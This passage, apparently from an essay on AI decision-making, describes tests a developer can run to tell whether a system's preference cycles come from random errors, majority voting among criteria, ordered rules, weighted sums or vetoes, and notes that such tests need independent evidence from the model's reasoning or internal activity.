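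The first step is to ask the same question many times with fixed wording and order. If the answers vary, the system may be drawing components at random, or it may have one ranking and sometimes make mistakes. Taking the majority answer over more and more runs helps to tell these apart. Cycles caused by occasional mistakes become rarer as the number of runs grows, while cycles caused by conflicting rankings can become more common. Another test is to add up the percentages of runs that favour each option over the next around the loop. The total can't exceed 200 per cent if the system selects at random among transitive rankings, but it would be close to 300 if the system reliably takes a majority vote among the three judges.

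Stable cycles suggest majority voting or an ordered rule with tolerances. The developer can tell these apart by increasing an option's existing lead on one criterion. The result of a majority vote stays the same, while an ordered rule's result changes suddenly when the lead passes a tolerance. A weighted sum's result changes when the extra lead outweighs the other criteria. Lowering one component's probability towards zero distinguishes multiplicative pooling from averaging, because only the product also approaches zero.

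A developer can detect a veto by changing the default option. If the system keeps whichever option it starts with, even when the alternative is made slightly better, it probably has a gap in its preferences. The developer can check this a second way by letting the system answer "no preference". If the components are separate programs, the developer can also add an exact copy of one. The copy gives that component more influence in a majority vote, an equally weighted sum or a random draw, but changes nothing under a veto.

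None of these tests shows that a single network contains the components its choices suggest. Chawla and colleagues propose looking for independent evidence in the reasoning a model writes before it answers or in its internal activity.
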